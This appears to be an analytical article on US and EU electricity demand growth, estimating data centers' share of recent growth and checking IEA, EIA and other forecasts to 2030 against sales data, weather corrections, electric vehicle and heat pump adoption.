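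Texas has grown even more than Virginia, and its growth is harder to interpret. Journyx added up EIA's figures for 2015 to 2025:

| Change in sales, 2015–2025, TWh | Commercial | Industrial |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | +37.5 | +64.8 |
| Virginia | +35.3 | −4.0 |
| All other states and Washington, D.C. | +59.9 | −5.1 |
| United States | +132.7 | +55.7 |

Texas and Virginia accounted for 55% of the national increase in commercial sales. Industrial sales outside Texas fell by 9 TWh. The Texas industrial increase may include sales to refineries, oil and gas fields, factories and some large computing sites, but the state totals don't separate them. In a 2025 forecast, EIA expected demand on the main Texas grid to grow by 7% that year and by more in 2026, as large data centers and cryptocurrency mines came online.

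Commercial electricity sales fell in 20 states over the decade, including California. Shehabi and colleagues rank California second to Virginia in data center electricity use, yet its commercial sales fell by 4.9 TWh. Efficiency and rooftop solar panels must have reduced other businesses' electricity purchases by more than data centers added. This supports the idea that sales to the rest of the commercial sector could have been flat nationally in 2025.

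Growth has also spread beyond the established centers. In Ohio, twelve-month commercial electricity sales overtook industrial sales in December 2024 and residential sales in August 2025. API's *The commercial sector is now the largest electricity consumer in Ohio* attributes this to data centers. API is the oil and gas industry's trade association and has an interest in the subject, since gas plants supply much of the new demand.

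### What could change the share

Some utilities classify customers by type of business and others by how much power they use, according to the notes to EIA's sales table. A large data center may therefore count as industrial in one place and commercial in another, and a utility can move customers between the two classes. In the first four months of 2026, commercial sales in Texas rose by 3.75 TWh while industrial sales fell by 3.80 TWh. This could be a coincidence, or utilities may have reclassified some large industrial customers as commercial.

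Whether data centers are classified as commercial or industrial customers doesn't affect Berkeley Lab's estimate, which doesn't use sales data, but it does weaken the comparison with commercial sales. If 5 TWh of the growth in data centers' electricity use was counted as industrial, use in the rest of the commercial sector grew by about 5 TWh in 2025 instead of staying flat.

Some data centers run their own gas turbines or other power plants. Berkeley Lab counts all the electricity that servers use, whatever its source, but utility sales exclude electricity that data centers generate themselves. If 5 TWh of the 42 TWh increase came from on-site plants and the national total excluded it, total growth would be 94 TWh instead of 89 TWh, and the data centers' share would be 45% instead of 47%.

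The true amount is unknown. Peterson (2026), in *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again*, reports that generation rose by 2.8%, or about 120 TWh, while sales rose by 83 TWh. Power line losses, trade with Canada and Mexico, and the timing of bills may explain much of the gap, but more on-site generation would also widen it.

Bitcoin miners run warehouses full of specialized computers, which Berkeley Lab excludes from its data center totals. Any growth in their electricity use is therefore part of the half of the 2025 increase in demand not attributed to data centers.

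EIA identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites and found the capacity of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW. Assuming these 101 sites ran at 80% of capacity, it estimated that they used about 70 TWh in 2023, equal to more than 40% of Berkeley Lab's revised estimate for all data centers that year. Shehabi and colleagues made a separate estimate based on the computing power of the worldwide Bitcoin network, the efficiency of mining machines and the US share of mining, and their best estimate was lower than EIA's.

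Mining's electricity use also rises and falls with the price of Bitcoin. Shehabi and colleagues found that each additional $1,000 in the price was associated with US miners using an extra 0.058 TWh a month. At that rate, a $30,000 rise in Bitcoin's average price from one year to the next would add about 21 TWh a year, half of what data centers added in 2025. This relationship probably overstates the effect of the price, because many miners moved to the United States after China banned mining in 2021. Even so, counting mining as part of data centers could noticeably change their share.

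The cold winter of 2025 added to total demand but had little effect on data centers, so it lowered their share. Because 2024 was a leap year, 2025 had one day fewer, which raised the share. The table uses a round figure of 20 TWh for the effect of weather, slightly less than the net increase in sales to homes in the winter and summer months.

| Basis | Data center growth, TWh | Total growth, TWh | Share |
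|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 as reported | 42 | 89 | 47% |
| Without the leap day in 2024 | 42 | 100 | 42% |
| Without 20 TWh of weather | 42 | 69 | 61% |
| Without either | 42 | 80 | 53% |
| 2024 and 2025 together | 66 | 202 | 33% |

The two corrections nearly cancel out, so "about half" is still a fair estimate of data centers' share of demand growth in 2025. They accounted for only about a third of the growth since 2023.

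Even that figure depends on the starting year, because demand was unusually low in 2023. Total sales rose by 131 TWh between 2022 and 2025. If data center demand grew by 18% in 2023, its average rate over the previous five years in Berkeley Lab's first study, it rose by roughly 90 TWh over the same three years, or about 70% of the total increase. Much of the rest of the growth in 2024 and 2025 was household demand recovering from its fall in 2023. In the first half of 2026, sales to homes fell again, by 4 TWh, while commercial sales rose by another 24 TWh.

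## The United States to 2030

The IEA expects US electricity demand to grow 1.9% a year, from 4,231 TWh in 2025 to 4,657 TWh in 2030. The total increase of 426 TWh averages about 85 TWh a year, slightly less than the 89 TWh added in 2025, so the agency expects growth to continue at about its recent pace. The 1.9% rate is still more than twice the average of the past decade.

### What the increase consists of

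*Electricity 2026* describes data centers' share of the US increase in four ways: "around half" in the summary, "about 50%" in the chapter on demand, "almost half" in the pages on the United States and "more than half" in the overview of the Americas. Exactly half would be 213 TWh. If "almost half" means 45% and "more than half" means 55%, the range is 192 to 234 TWh, a difference of 42 TWh, or about as much as US data centers added in all of 2025.

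An older projection points to the lower part of that range. *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the IEA's April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, projected that US data centers would use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 130%. About 45 TWh of that increase came in 2025, which leaves 195 TWh for the next five years, or 46% of the 426 TWh. The IEA's announcement of the 2025 report, *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*, also used the phrase "almost half", which is probably the most accurate of the four phrases.

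Either way, data centers would add about 40 TWh a year, no more than they did in 2025. Because the base is growing, their percentage growth would slow to an average of 13–14% a year, compared with Berkeley Lab's estimate of 22% for 2025.

The rest of the increase is also between 190 and 235 TWh. The IEA expects growth in homes and other buildings to come largely from air conditioning and heat pumps. For industry, it cites new semiconductor and battery factories and companies moving production back to the United States. The growing number of electric vehicles also adds to demand. If heat pumps, vehicles and other electrification made up half of this remainder, they would account for about a quarter of US growth.

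A factory that draws a steady 200 MW uses 1.75 TWh a year, so it takes more than twenty such factories to add as much demand as data centers add in one year. An electric car driven 12,000 miles a year at 0.3 kWh a mile uses 3,600 kWh, so ten million more of them would add 36 TWh to annual demand.

The IEA expects industry to contribute to demand growth, a change from 2025, when industrial sales barely grew. The EIA also expects a pickup, with its October forecast, as reported by Enerdata, showing industrial consumption growing by 1.2% in 2026 and 2.7% in 2027. Industrial sales are a little over 1,000 TWh, so 2.7% growth would add nearly 30 TWh, about a third of a typical year's growth in total demand in the IEA's forecast.

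### How the IEA projects data center demand

The IEA bases its model on computer industry analysts' forecasts of how many servers manufacturers will ship over the next five years, and converts those shipments into electricity use. Berkeley Lab makes the same kind of bottom-up estimate, but the IEA applies the method to future years. The most important input is the number of accelerators, the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models.

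*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) updated the projection in April 2026. In its central projection, the Base Case, annual accelerator shipments grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, when about 20 GW of AI servers enter service worldwide each year. As in Berkeley Lab's model, their electricity use depends on how heavily they are used and on PUE. With a PUE of 1.15, one year's shipments would use 101 TWh a year if the servers averaged 50% of full power, and 121 TWh if they averaged 60%. These percentages are illustrative, and some new servers replace old ones, but the difference shows why a forecast of electricity use can be wrong even when the chip count is right.

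According to the IEA, leading AI chips have gained roughly 30–40% in performance per watt each year, and the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance has halved about every eight months. In a model based on server shipments, better software does not reduce electricity use by itself, because a server that handles twice as many queries an hour uses about the same power as before. Consumption falls only if companies then buy fewer servers or leave more of them idle, and so far companies have used the extra capacity for more work.

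In the IEA's Base Case, data centers worldwide use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of the April 2026 report. A year earlier the agency had projected 945 TWh. Use at AI-focused data centers roughly triples to 465 TWh, an increase of a little over 300 TWh. Conventional data centers add the other 150 TWh or so, about a third of the growth.

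The IEA also has three alternative cases. The figures for 2035 are from the April 2025 edition.

| Case | Main assumption | World data center use in 2035, TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, and supply bottlenecks ease | over 1,700 |
| Base | Industry's shipment forecasts, limited by supply | about 1,200 |
| High Efficiency | Same services from more efficient software and equipment | about 970 |
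| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption and construction delays | about 700 |

In the original Lift-Off Case, global data center electricity use tripled by 2030 to about 1,250 TWh, 300 TWh more than in the Base Case. The United States accounts for about 45% of world growth in the Base Case. If it accounted for the same share of the extra 300 TWh, its data centers would use about 135 TWh more in 2030 than the IEA expects. In 2026 the agency judged that shortages had made such a steep rise before 2030 less likely, but that growth after 2030 could be higher than it had thought.

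### Forecasts with other methods and horizons

EIA publishes two forecasts of its own. The short-term forecast is updated every month and covers sales to each class of customer through the end of the following year. In October, it forecast that total US consumption would grow by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, an average of 1.9%, the same as the IEA's.

Data centers fall mostly in EIA's commercial class, where the October forecast had sales growing 3.7% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027. On sales of about 1,500 TWh, that is about 55 TWh and then 43 TWh, or about 60% of total growth over the two years. Data centers could account for that full 60% if other commercial customers' use stayed flat. If that use grew by 0.5% a year, data centers' share of total growth would be a little over half.

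EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) has eleven cases with different assumptions about policy, prices or technology. Across them, electricity consumption grows by 0.9% to 1.6% a year through 2050. At those rates, the United States would add about 195 to 350 TWh in five years. In every case, that is less than the IEA expects. But these rates are averages over 25 years, and growth could easily be faster in the first five. EIA also says the cases are not predictions. This year it renamed its "Reference case" the "Counterfactual Baseline" because people kept taking it for the most likely outcome.

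Electric vehicles and data center servers together account for 50–80% of the growth in EIA's cases. Servers alone use 446 TWh in 2050 in the baseline and 818 TWh in a high-demand case, according to EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026). Much of the difference may come from the baseline's assumption, absent from the high-demand case, that servers' average power draw falls by an extra 10% every three years after 2040. Over ten years, that reduction compounds to about 30%. If it applied to every server in use, it would lower 818 TWh to about 575 TWh, closing almost two-thirds of the gap.

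When it announced the outlook, EIA described data centers as "emerging as the dominant driver" of long-term growth. In its high-demand case, however, servers account for only about 35% of the growth in total consumption by 2050, excluding the electricity used to cool them. Their use rises by some 710 TWh, from about 105 TWh in 2025, while total consumption grows by roughly 2,000 TWh.

The Climate Leadership Council, a policy group that has campaigned for a carbon tax, arrived at nearly the same share in August 2026. In its model, US demand grows by 2,311 TWh between 2022 and 2050:

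| Source of growth, 2022–2050 | TWh | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 752 | 33% |
| Homes and other commercial customers | 595 | 26% |
| Electric vehicles | 519 | 22% |
| Industry | 445 | 19% |

The council's total is about 83 TWh a year, almost the same as the IEA's 85 TWh, but it attributes a third of the growth to data centers, while the IEA attributes half. Most of that difference is probably due to the forecasts' different time horizons. The council took its data center figures to 2028 from US Department of Energy projections and then assumed that growth would level off as the market became saturated. If it used the middle of Berkeley Lab's original range for 2028, data centers add some 300 TWh in the first six years and only about 20 TWh a year after that. Demand from electric vehicles grows slowly at first and faster later, because it takes decades to replace the cars on the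 road. A forecast that stops in 2030 therefore covers the years when data center demand is growing near its fastest, but only the early part of the growth from vehicles.

Grid operators and utilities forecast peak demand in GW because they need enough power plants for the hour of highest demand. For large loads, they start with the capacity customers have requested. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, reviews these forecasts. The IEA cites NERC's assessment for the winter of 2025–2026, which reported that winter demand was growing at its fastest rate in recent years, especially in regions with new data centers. The IEA also forecasts rising demand, but a peak forecast is a poor guide to yearly consumption because a cold snap can set a record for one evening and add very little to the year's total.

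PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, holds auctions to secure enough power plants for future years. Its auction for 2028/2029 fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to a news report (EconoTimes, 2026). The requirement is the forecast peak plus a reserve, so an inflated forecast of data center demand would also inflate the shortfall.

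### Why the data center forecast could be too high

Requests for grid connections are a bad basis for a forecast. A developer who wants to build one data center can apply to several utilities and build wherever power is available first, so the same project may be in several queues. In Texas, the queue of large loads grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to 130 GW four months later and over 230 GW in January 2026, while the state grid's record demand is 85 GW. The IEA's 213 TWh of growth for data centers nationwide is equivalent to an average load of only 24 GW.

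The IEA warns that only "a limited and uncertain share" of these projects may go ahead. Many grid operators now ask for larger deposits and stricter proof that a project is ready, which should remove some of the speculative ones. Duplicate requests don't directly inflate the IEA's forecast, however, because the IEA counts servers rather than requests.

Shortages are a more serious risk to a forecast based on shipments. AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. A new factory takes about two years to start production, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027. Analysts cited by the IEA think current production can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year until then. The Base Case is broadly in line with that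 limit, which leaves little margin if memory production falls short.

Data centers also face long waits for equipment and grid connections. Waiting times average two to three years for transformers and around five years for gas turbines, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. The turbine delays matter because the IEA expects gas and solar power to meet most of the new US demand. A turbine ordered today would arrive around 2031. Until then, additional gas power has to come from turbines already on order and from existing plants running more. The power system has some spare capacity because gas-fired generation fell by 3.6% in 2025 and owners have postponed closing coal plants. They had expected to retire 15 GW of coal capacity that year but had retired less than 1 GW by November.

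Data center construction could run short of money before it runs short of equipment. The IEA's projection implies that companies will invest $3.9 trillion in data centers worldwide between 2026 and 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. The largest cloud companies and their newer rivals have announced $715 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly for data centers. Spending would therefore have to stay a little above the 2026 level through 2030. But the 2026 spending already uses almost all the cash these companies generate, and they have begun to borrow heavily. If lenders lost confidence in the returns from AI, construction could slow within a year or two.

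Local opposition has so far had a smaller effect. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data center, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. At that cost, the projects would have drawn roughly 2 GW, or up to about 20 TWh a year. Some of them may still go ahead, there or elsewhere.

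### Why it could be too low

To meet the IEA's forecast, US data centers need to add only as much electricity demand each year as they did in 2025. The largest technology companies planned to raise their capital spending by about 75% in 2026. Higher memory prices will absorb some of that money, and much of it will be spent abroad, but the increase will very likely still lead to some additional demand growth in the United States.

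The forecast also implies a smaller US share of world growth in data center electricity use. That share was nearly two-thirds in 2025, but the implied US increase of 195 to 213 TWh from 2025 to 2030 would be 42–46% of the world increase. If the share stayed at two-thirds, US data centers would add about 300 TWh. The IEA may be right that China and other countries will catch up, but the change would have to begin soon. Berkeley Lab expects US use to rise much faster, and its central forecast for 2028 is already higher than the 425 to 445 TWh implied by the IEA's figures for 2030.

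AI is becoming more energy-intensive to use. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini model took 0.24 watt-hours. Even at 1 watt-hour each, ten billion questions a day would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use today. Simple chat cannot justify the current construction boom. Agents use more energy because they carry out tasks in many steps. The IEA estimates that an agent using a reasoning model might need about 50 watt-hours for a moderately complex task, counting only the AI chips. Ten billion such tasks a day would use over 180 TWh a year. The estimate is rough, and energy use per task is falling quickly, but agents can run unattended for hours, so people's time does not limit how much they are used.

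Some developers are avoiding the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas plants. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power could supply data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, although only about a fifth of the US projects it tracks have started clearing land or building. On-site power would be expensive because, for reliability, a site without other supply has to install 30–70% more capacity than it needs. It would also make the forecast harder to check, because utilities' sales would not include this electricity, which comes to 88 TWh a year for 10 GW of steady supply.

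The IEA's figure seems more likely to be too low than too high. For it to be too high, data centers' yearly additions would have to fall below their 2025 level, which would probably take a financial reversal or a severe shortage of chips or power. A somewhat steeper rise requires only that some of the money already committed turns into working data centers. The size of the Texas queue does not justify expecting a rise several times as large as the IEA's figure.

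### The end of the federal tax credits

Electric vehicles and heat pumps have lost much of their federal support. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law in July 2025, new electric cars bought after September 30 of that year no longer qualify for a tax credit of up to $7,500. Heat pumps installed after December 31 no longer qualify for a credit of up to $2,000. Both changes should slow electrification, but they affect electricity demand differently.

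Slower sales of electric vehicles would reduce electricity demand gradually. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year. If the electric share of sales were 10 percentage points lower than otherwise in each year from 2026 to 2030, there would be 8 million fewer electric vehicles on the road by the end of 2030. At 3,600 kWh a year each, those vehicles would have used about 29 TWh annually, or 7% of the demand growth the IEA expects. If nothing else changed, data centers' share of growth would rise from 50% to 54%.

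Emissions rules probably matter more than the vehicle credits in the long run. All of EIA's long-term cases assume the credits end early. In the cases that keep the Environmental Protection Agency's emission standards for model years 2027 to 2032, electric cars still reach about 53% of sales by 2032. In the cases that remove the standards, their share rises gradually to only around 20% by 2050. Electric cars then make up 18% of the cars on the road in 2050, instead of 40–46%, and total electricity sales are 9% lower than in the baseline. EIA assumed only the laws and rules in force in December 2025, so most of its cases keep the standards.

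The Climate Leadership Council's forecast is also sensitive to electric vehicle adoption. It projects 97 million electric vehicles on US roads by 2050, equal to about a third of today's cars and light trucks. If the share were 18%, as in EIA's cases without the standards, vehicles would add about 240 TWh less demand, and data centers' share of demand growth to 2050 would rise from 33% to 36%.

Higher gasoline prices offset a little of the lost support for electric cars. The October edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that gasoline will average $3.91 a gallon in 2026, up from $3.10 in 2025, because of the disruption to Middle Eastern oil. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, the fuel savings from an electric car over a 30-mile-per-gallon gasoline car rise from about $620 to $910 a year, even with higher household electricity prices. The extra savings of about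 $290 a year would take 26 years to make up for a lost $7,500 credit. EIA also expects gasoline to become cheaper in 2027, which would reduce the savings.

For heat pumps, it is uncertain whether the end of the credit will raise or lower electricity demand. A house that needs 10,000 kWh of heat a year would use 10,000 kWh of electricity with ordinary electric heaters, but about 3,300 kWh with a heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity. If the end of the credit leads a household to keep its gas furnace, electricity demand is about 3,300 kWh lower than it would have been. If it leads a household to keep its electric heaters, demand is about 6,700 kWh higher, enough to offset two households that keep their gas furnaces.

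Fuel prices give most households little reason to switch to heat pumps this winter. EIA expects homes that heat with natural gas or propane, around half of all homes, to spend less on those fuels than last winter, and homes with electric heating to spend slightly more. Heating oil costs over 30% more than a year ago, but only about 3% of households use it. For heat pumps to add noticeably to US electricity demand by 2030, as the IEA expects, households would have to replace gas furnaces with less federal help and no clear saving on fuel.

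### The first year of the forecast

US electricity demand is growing slightly faster in 2026 than the IEA forecast. The IEA's rate of 1.9% would add about 82 TWh in the first year, while EIA's October forecast of 2.2% would add about 92 TWh. The November edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts growth in total US power plant generation at 2.6%, from 4,425 to 4,539 TWh. Generation differs from consumption, and the last weeks of the year are still a forecast, but growth well below 1.9% now looks unlikely.

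However, a severe winter storm and an unusually hot summer helped raise demand in 2026, and EIA expects generation to grow by only 1.2% in 2027, partly because it assumes a milder summer. In successive forecasts, EIA shifted expected growth from 2027 to 2026. The table combines EIA's January announcement with its later forecasts as reported by the trade publication Facilities Dive in May, Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) in July, and Enerdata in October.

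| EIA forecast made in | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | Both years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| May 2026 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| July 2026 | 1.8% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| October 2026 | 2.2% | 1.6% | 3.8% |

EIA's forecast of demand growth in 2026 more than doubled during the year, but its two-year total was almost the same in October as in January. At the IEA's pace, demand would grow 3.9% over two years. EIA's estimates support the IEA's trend, but the strong result for 2026 alone is weak evidence that growth is accelerating. EIA was less certain of this early in the year. It also tested a scenario in which demand in regions with many new data centers grew 50% faster than in its February forecast.

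Metered sales partly indicate whether data centers are adding as much demand as the IEA expects. Commercial sales rose by 24 TWh in the first half of 2026, before most of the summer heat. Up to 4 TWh of that may be from Texas customers whom utilities had previously counted as industrial. Without those 4 TWh, the increase is 20 TWh, or 40 TWh at an annual rate. If sales to other commercial customers were flat, as they may have been in 2025, data centers' electricity use grew at almost exactly the pace the IEA projected.

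Between May and October, the EIA cut its forecast for growth in commercial electricity sales in 2027 from 5.3%, or about 80 TWh, to 2.8%, or 43 TWh. Even if data centers accounted for all of that growth, they would add only about as much in 2027 as the IEA forecasts per year, roughly 40 TWh, and any steeper rise would have to come later in the decade.

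## The European Union

Electricity demand in the European Union is rising again, but unlike American demand it is still below its level of a few years ago. It fell in 2022 and 2023, when gas shortages raised energy prices sharply, then rose by 39 TWh (1.6%) in 2024 and 23 TWh (0.9%) in 2025. The IEA does not expect it to regain its 2021 level before 2028. Factories have regained very little of the demand they lost, so the larger their share of the total loss, the more of the recent increase is new demand from other users rather than recovery.

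### What was lost and what came back

Industrial electricity use fell by about 6% a year in 2022 and 2023, as energy-intensive companies cut production. It then rose by nearly 2% in 2024 and was roughly flat in 2025, which leaves it about 10% below its 2021 level.

The table combines these percentages with two assumed round figures for 2021, 900 TWh for industrial demand (a little over a third of the total) and 2,600 TWh for total demand. The second figure is the top of the scale on the IEA's chart of changes since 2021, and the true total may be slightly lower. For 2030 the table uses the IEA's forecast.

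| EU electricity demand, TWh | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 900 | 795 | 810 | 860 |
| Everything else | 1,700 | 1,635 | 1,680 | 1,925 |
| Total | 2,600 | 2,430 | 2,490 | 2,785 |

By this estimate, homes, businesses and transport together used about 20 TWh less electricity in 2025 than in 2021, while industry used about 90 TWh less. Nearly three-quarters of the increase in demand since 2023 came from outside industry.

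Some of that increase is a recovery, because many households turned down their heating during the energy crisis and have since turned it up again. Electric cars, heat pumps and data centers added new demand in the same years, and the totals don't show how much of the increase came from each.

### Correcting for the weather

EU demand grew by 0.9% in 2025, or about 23 TWh. The IEA estimates that it would have grown by about 0.6%, or 15 TWh, if the weather had been the same as in 2024, so weather accounts for roughly a third of the growth.

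A typical weather correction starts with several years of demand and temperature data. Analysts work out how much electricity use rises with each additional heating or cooling degree day, after allowing for weekends, holidays and the state of the economy. They then apply those rates to the change in the weather:

weather effect = (TWh per heating degree day × change in heating degree days) + (TWh per cooling degree day × change in cooling degree days)

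corrected growth = actual growth − weather effect

Suppose that in some country each heating degree day adds 0.04 TWh of demand and each cooling degree day adds 0.05 TWh. If one year has 100 more heating degree days and 20 more cooling degree days than the year before, the weather added 4 TWh for heating and 1 TWh for cooling. If demand rose by 12 TWh, the weather-corrected increase is 7 TWh.

The same cold day adds far more electricity demand in France, where many homes have electric heating, than in a country that heats mainly with gas, so a single calculation for the whole EU would be misleading. The IEA reports the effect of weather on demand for four groups of countries. In 2025, a colder winter raised heating demand in most of the EU but not in the north. Summer was hotter in Spain and France, and the increase in cooling demand there outweighed a decline in the rest of the EU.

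The IEA's chart also separates the effect of weather from the effect of new equipment. The extra electricity an old air conditioner uses during a heat wave counts as weather, while the electricity a newly installed one uses counts as growth in the number of air conditioners. The separation is imperfect because people also buy air conditioners during heat waves.

The choice of reference year also matters. The IEA's 0.6% is the growth expected if 2025 had had the same weather as 2024, rather than normal weather. If 2024's winter was unusually mild, the calculation would count a return to normal cold in 2025 as a temporary boost to demand, even though later winters might be just as cold. Using a long-term average instead would avoid this problem, but Europe's summers are getting hotter, so an average of the past 20 or 30 years understates how much cooling people now need.

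As in the United States, the leap day has the opposite effect from the weather. It added nearly 7 TWh to EU demand in 2024, which makes growth in 2025 look smaller. If the IEA's correction covers only the weather, adding back those 7 TWh raises the underlying increase to about 22 TWh, almost exactly the uncorrected figure. Underlying growth in 2025 was therefore probably between 0.6% and 0.9%, which is slow at either end of the range.

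### Electricity that never reaches the grid

The IEA's growth rates include the solar power that homes and businesses generate and use themselves. Suppose a household uses 4,000 kWh a year, all from the grid, and then installs solar panels that cover 1,200 kWh of its use. Statistics based on grid deliveries would show its demand falling by 30%, to 2,800 kWh, even though it uses as much electricity as before.

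Only an increase in on-site use affects the growth rate, because a constant amount would raise total demand without changing the yearly increase. On-site use has been rising quickly in Europe, as total solar output grew by 22% in 2025. Each additional 5 TWh of on-site use adds about 0.2 percentage points to EU demand growth. If on-site use rose by 10 TWh in 2025, for example, demand measured at the grid would have grown by only 13 TWh, or 0.5%.

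Including on-site use is right for measuring how much electricity people consume, but it makes the figure less certain. Few countries meter this electricity directly, so analysts usually estimate it from the number of panels, sunshine and the share of output that owners are assumed to use themselves.

The effect will be larger by 2030. The IEA expects the EU to add more than 400 GW of renewable capacity in five years. Solar makes up 70% of this, and about half of the solar, or 140 GW, will be on rooftops and other small sites. If each gigawatt generates about 1 TWh a year and owners use a third of it on site, on-site use would rise by almost 50 TWh, about a sixth of the demand growth the IEA forecasts. Anyone checking the forecast against grid data would have to add this use back.

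### The forecast to 2030

The IEA expects EU electricity demand to rise by 295 TWh, from 2,492 TWh in 2025 to 2,787 TWh in 2030. This is an average of 2.3% a year, which the summary of *Electricity 2026* rounds to "around 2%". Growth of exactly 2% a year would leave demand in 2030 about 36 TWh lower.

The web version of the IEA's demand chapter gives approximate figures for two sectors, and the rest follows by subtraction.

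| Sector | Increase, 2025–2030, TWh | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, including data centers | up to about 145 | up to about 49% |
| Transport | more than 100 | more than 34% |
| Industry | about 50 | about 17% |
| Total | 295 | 100% |

Within buildings, the IEA expects cooling, heat pumps and growth in commercial premises to account for most of the increase, and data centers for "a sizeable share". If "most" means more than half, data centers add less than about 70 TWh, or under a quarter of total growth. In April 2025, the IEA's *Energy and AI* projected a smaller increase of a little over 45 TWh between 2024 and 2030 for data centers in all of Europe, including Britain and Norway, using the same server-shipment model as the American projection. That would be at most about 15% of the EU's growth, compared with around half in the United States.

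Electrification contributes much more to the growth in demand than data centers do. If it made up nearly all of the growth in transport, half of the growth in industry and, through heat pumps, a quarter of the growth in buildings, it would account for about 55% of the total. The fractions for industry and buildings are guesses, but the growth in transport alone is more than twice the 45 TWh from data centers.

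To meet the forecast, EU electricity demand has to grow by an average of 59 TWh a year. It grew by 23 TWh in 2025, or 15 TWh after correcting for weather, so yearly growth would have to be between two and a half and four times as large. Even in 2024, when industry contributed to the growth, demand rose by only 39 TWh.

The IEA seems to expect growth to start slowly. At a steady 2.3% a year, demand would reach about 2,605 TWh in 2027, already around the 2021 level. For demand to return to that level only in 2028, growth has to be below average in the first two years and above average later. Growth in 2026 could therefore fall a little short of 59 TWh without contradicting the forecast.

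### Electric cars

Electric car sales are the strongest evidence for the forecast. Battery-electric cars rose from 13.6% of new EU car registrations in 2024 to 17.4% in 2025, or 1,880,370 cars, according to Carbon Brief's *EVs just outsold petrol cars in EU for first time ever* (2026). The EU tightened its carbon dioxide limits for new cars in 2025 but let manufacturers meet them as an average over 2025 to 2027, so a company that missed its 2025 target must make up for it by selling more electric cars by 2027.

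Sales have accelerated since. In the first ten months of 2026, buyers registered 2.21 million battery-electric cars, 50% more than a year earlier, and their market share rose from 16.4% to 23.4%. Registrations rose by 79.4% in France and 60.7% in Germany. These figures come from the carmakers' association ACEA, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Europe's car market grew by 5.4% over the past 10 months* (2026). In October alone, registrations rose by 61.4% to 279,799, almost 30% of the market. That was nearly 70,000 more than gasoline and diesel cars combined (Nedelea, *EVs Outsold Gas And Diesel Cars Combined In The EU In October*, 2026). The gasoline and diesel count excludes hybrids, which still outsell electric cars.

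*EU-Neuzulassungen* (2026), a report on the same figures in the Austrian business magazine *trend*, attributes the increase partly to high fuel prices. Some of the increase could fade if gasoline becomes cheaper, though the emission limits will remain.

Even at this pace, cars add electricity demand slowly. A car driven 15,000 km a year at 0.2 kWh per kilometer uses 3,000 kWh. If November and December match October, buyers will have registered nearly 2.8 million battery-electric cars in 2026. These will use about 8 TWh in a full year, while the forecast for transport requires more than 20 TWh a year.

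A larger market share for electric cars would close part of the gap. If EU buyers register 11 million new cars a year and the battery-electric share rises evenly from 25% in 2026 to 60% in 2030, about 23 million more electric cars would be on the road, using some 70 TWh a year. At 3,600 kWh per car, the figure assumed earlier for American cars, they would use 84 TWh. Both results are below 100 TWh and slightly overstate the increase by 2030, because cars bought late that year would charge for only a few months.

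The remainder would have to come from plug-in hybrids, vans, buses, trains and trucks. Trucks have the greatest potential, since a truck that covers 100,000 km a year at 1.2 kWh per kilometer uses as much electricity as 40 cars. But adding 30 TWh would take 250,000 such trucks, and EU buyers register only about 300,000 new trucks of all kinds each year. There is good evidence for the IEA's view that transport will use more electricity, but more than 100 TWh by 2030 requires electric vehicles to spread considerably faster than they have even in 2026.

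### Heat pumps and cooling

The evidence for heat pumps is weaker. Sales fell in the first half of 2024 and rose by an average of 9% across 13 European countries in the first half of 2025, according to the IEA, but remained below their 2022 record.

Low heat pump sales slow the growth in electricity demand but do not reverse it, because each heat pump that replaces a boiler adds to electricity use for as long as it runs. A heat pump as efficient as the one in the American example uses about 4,000 kWh of electricity a year in a home that needs 12,000 kWh of heat. If two million such homes switched from boilers every year, annual demand would rise by a further 8 TWh each year. Two million sales would add less than that, since some buyers are replacing electric heaters or older heat pumps.

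Two changes should help heat pump sales. Since January 2025, EU rules have barred governments from subsidizing new boilers that run only on fossil fuels. In 2026, gas prices nearly doubled while electricity prices did not, according to Eurelectric's *Electricity weathered energy shocks in 2026* (2026). Eurelectric represents the European electricity industry and has an interest in promoting electric heating, but the direction of the price change does favor heat pumps.

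The size of the advantage depends on what households pay for gas and electricity. A boiler that turns 90% of its fuel into useful heat needs 1.11 kWh of gas for each kilowatt-hour of heat, while the heat pump needs 0.33 kWh of electricity. The heat pump is cheaper to run when electricity costs less than about 3.3 times as much as gas per kWh. With gas at 10 cents per kWh and electricity at 30 cents, it saves 10%. If gas rises to 12 cents and electricity to 31 cents, it saves 22%. But taxes, network charges and fixed contracts keep household prices from closely following wholesale prices, and the household still has to pay for the heat pump itself.

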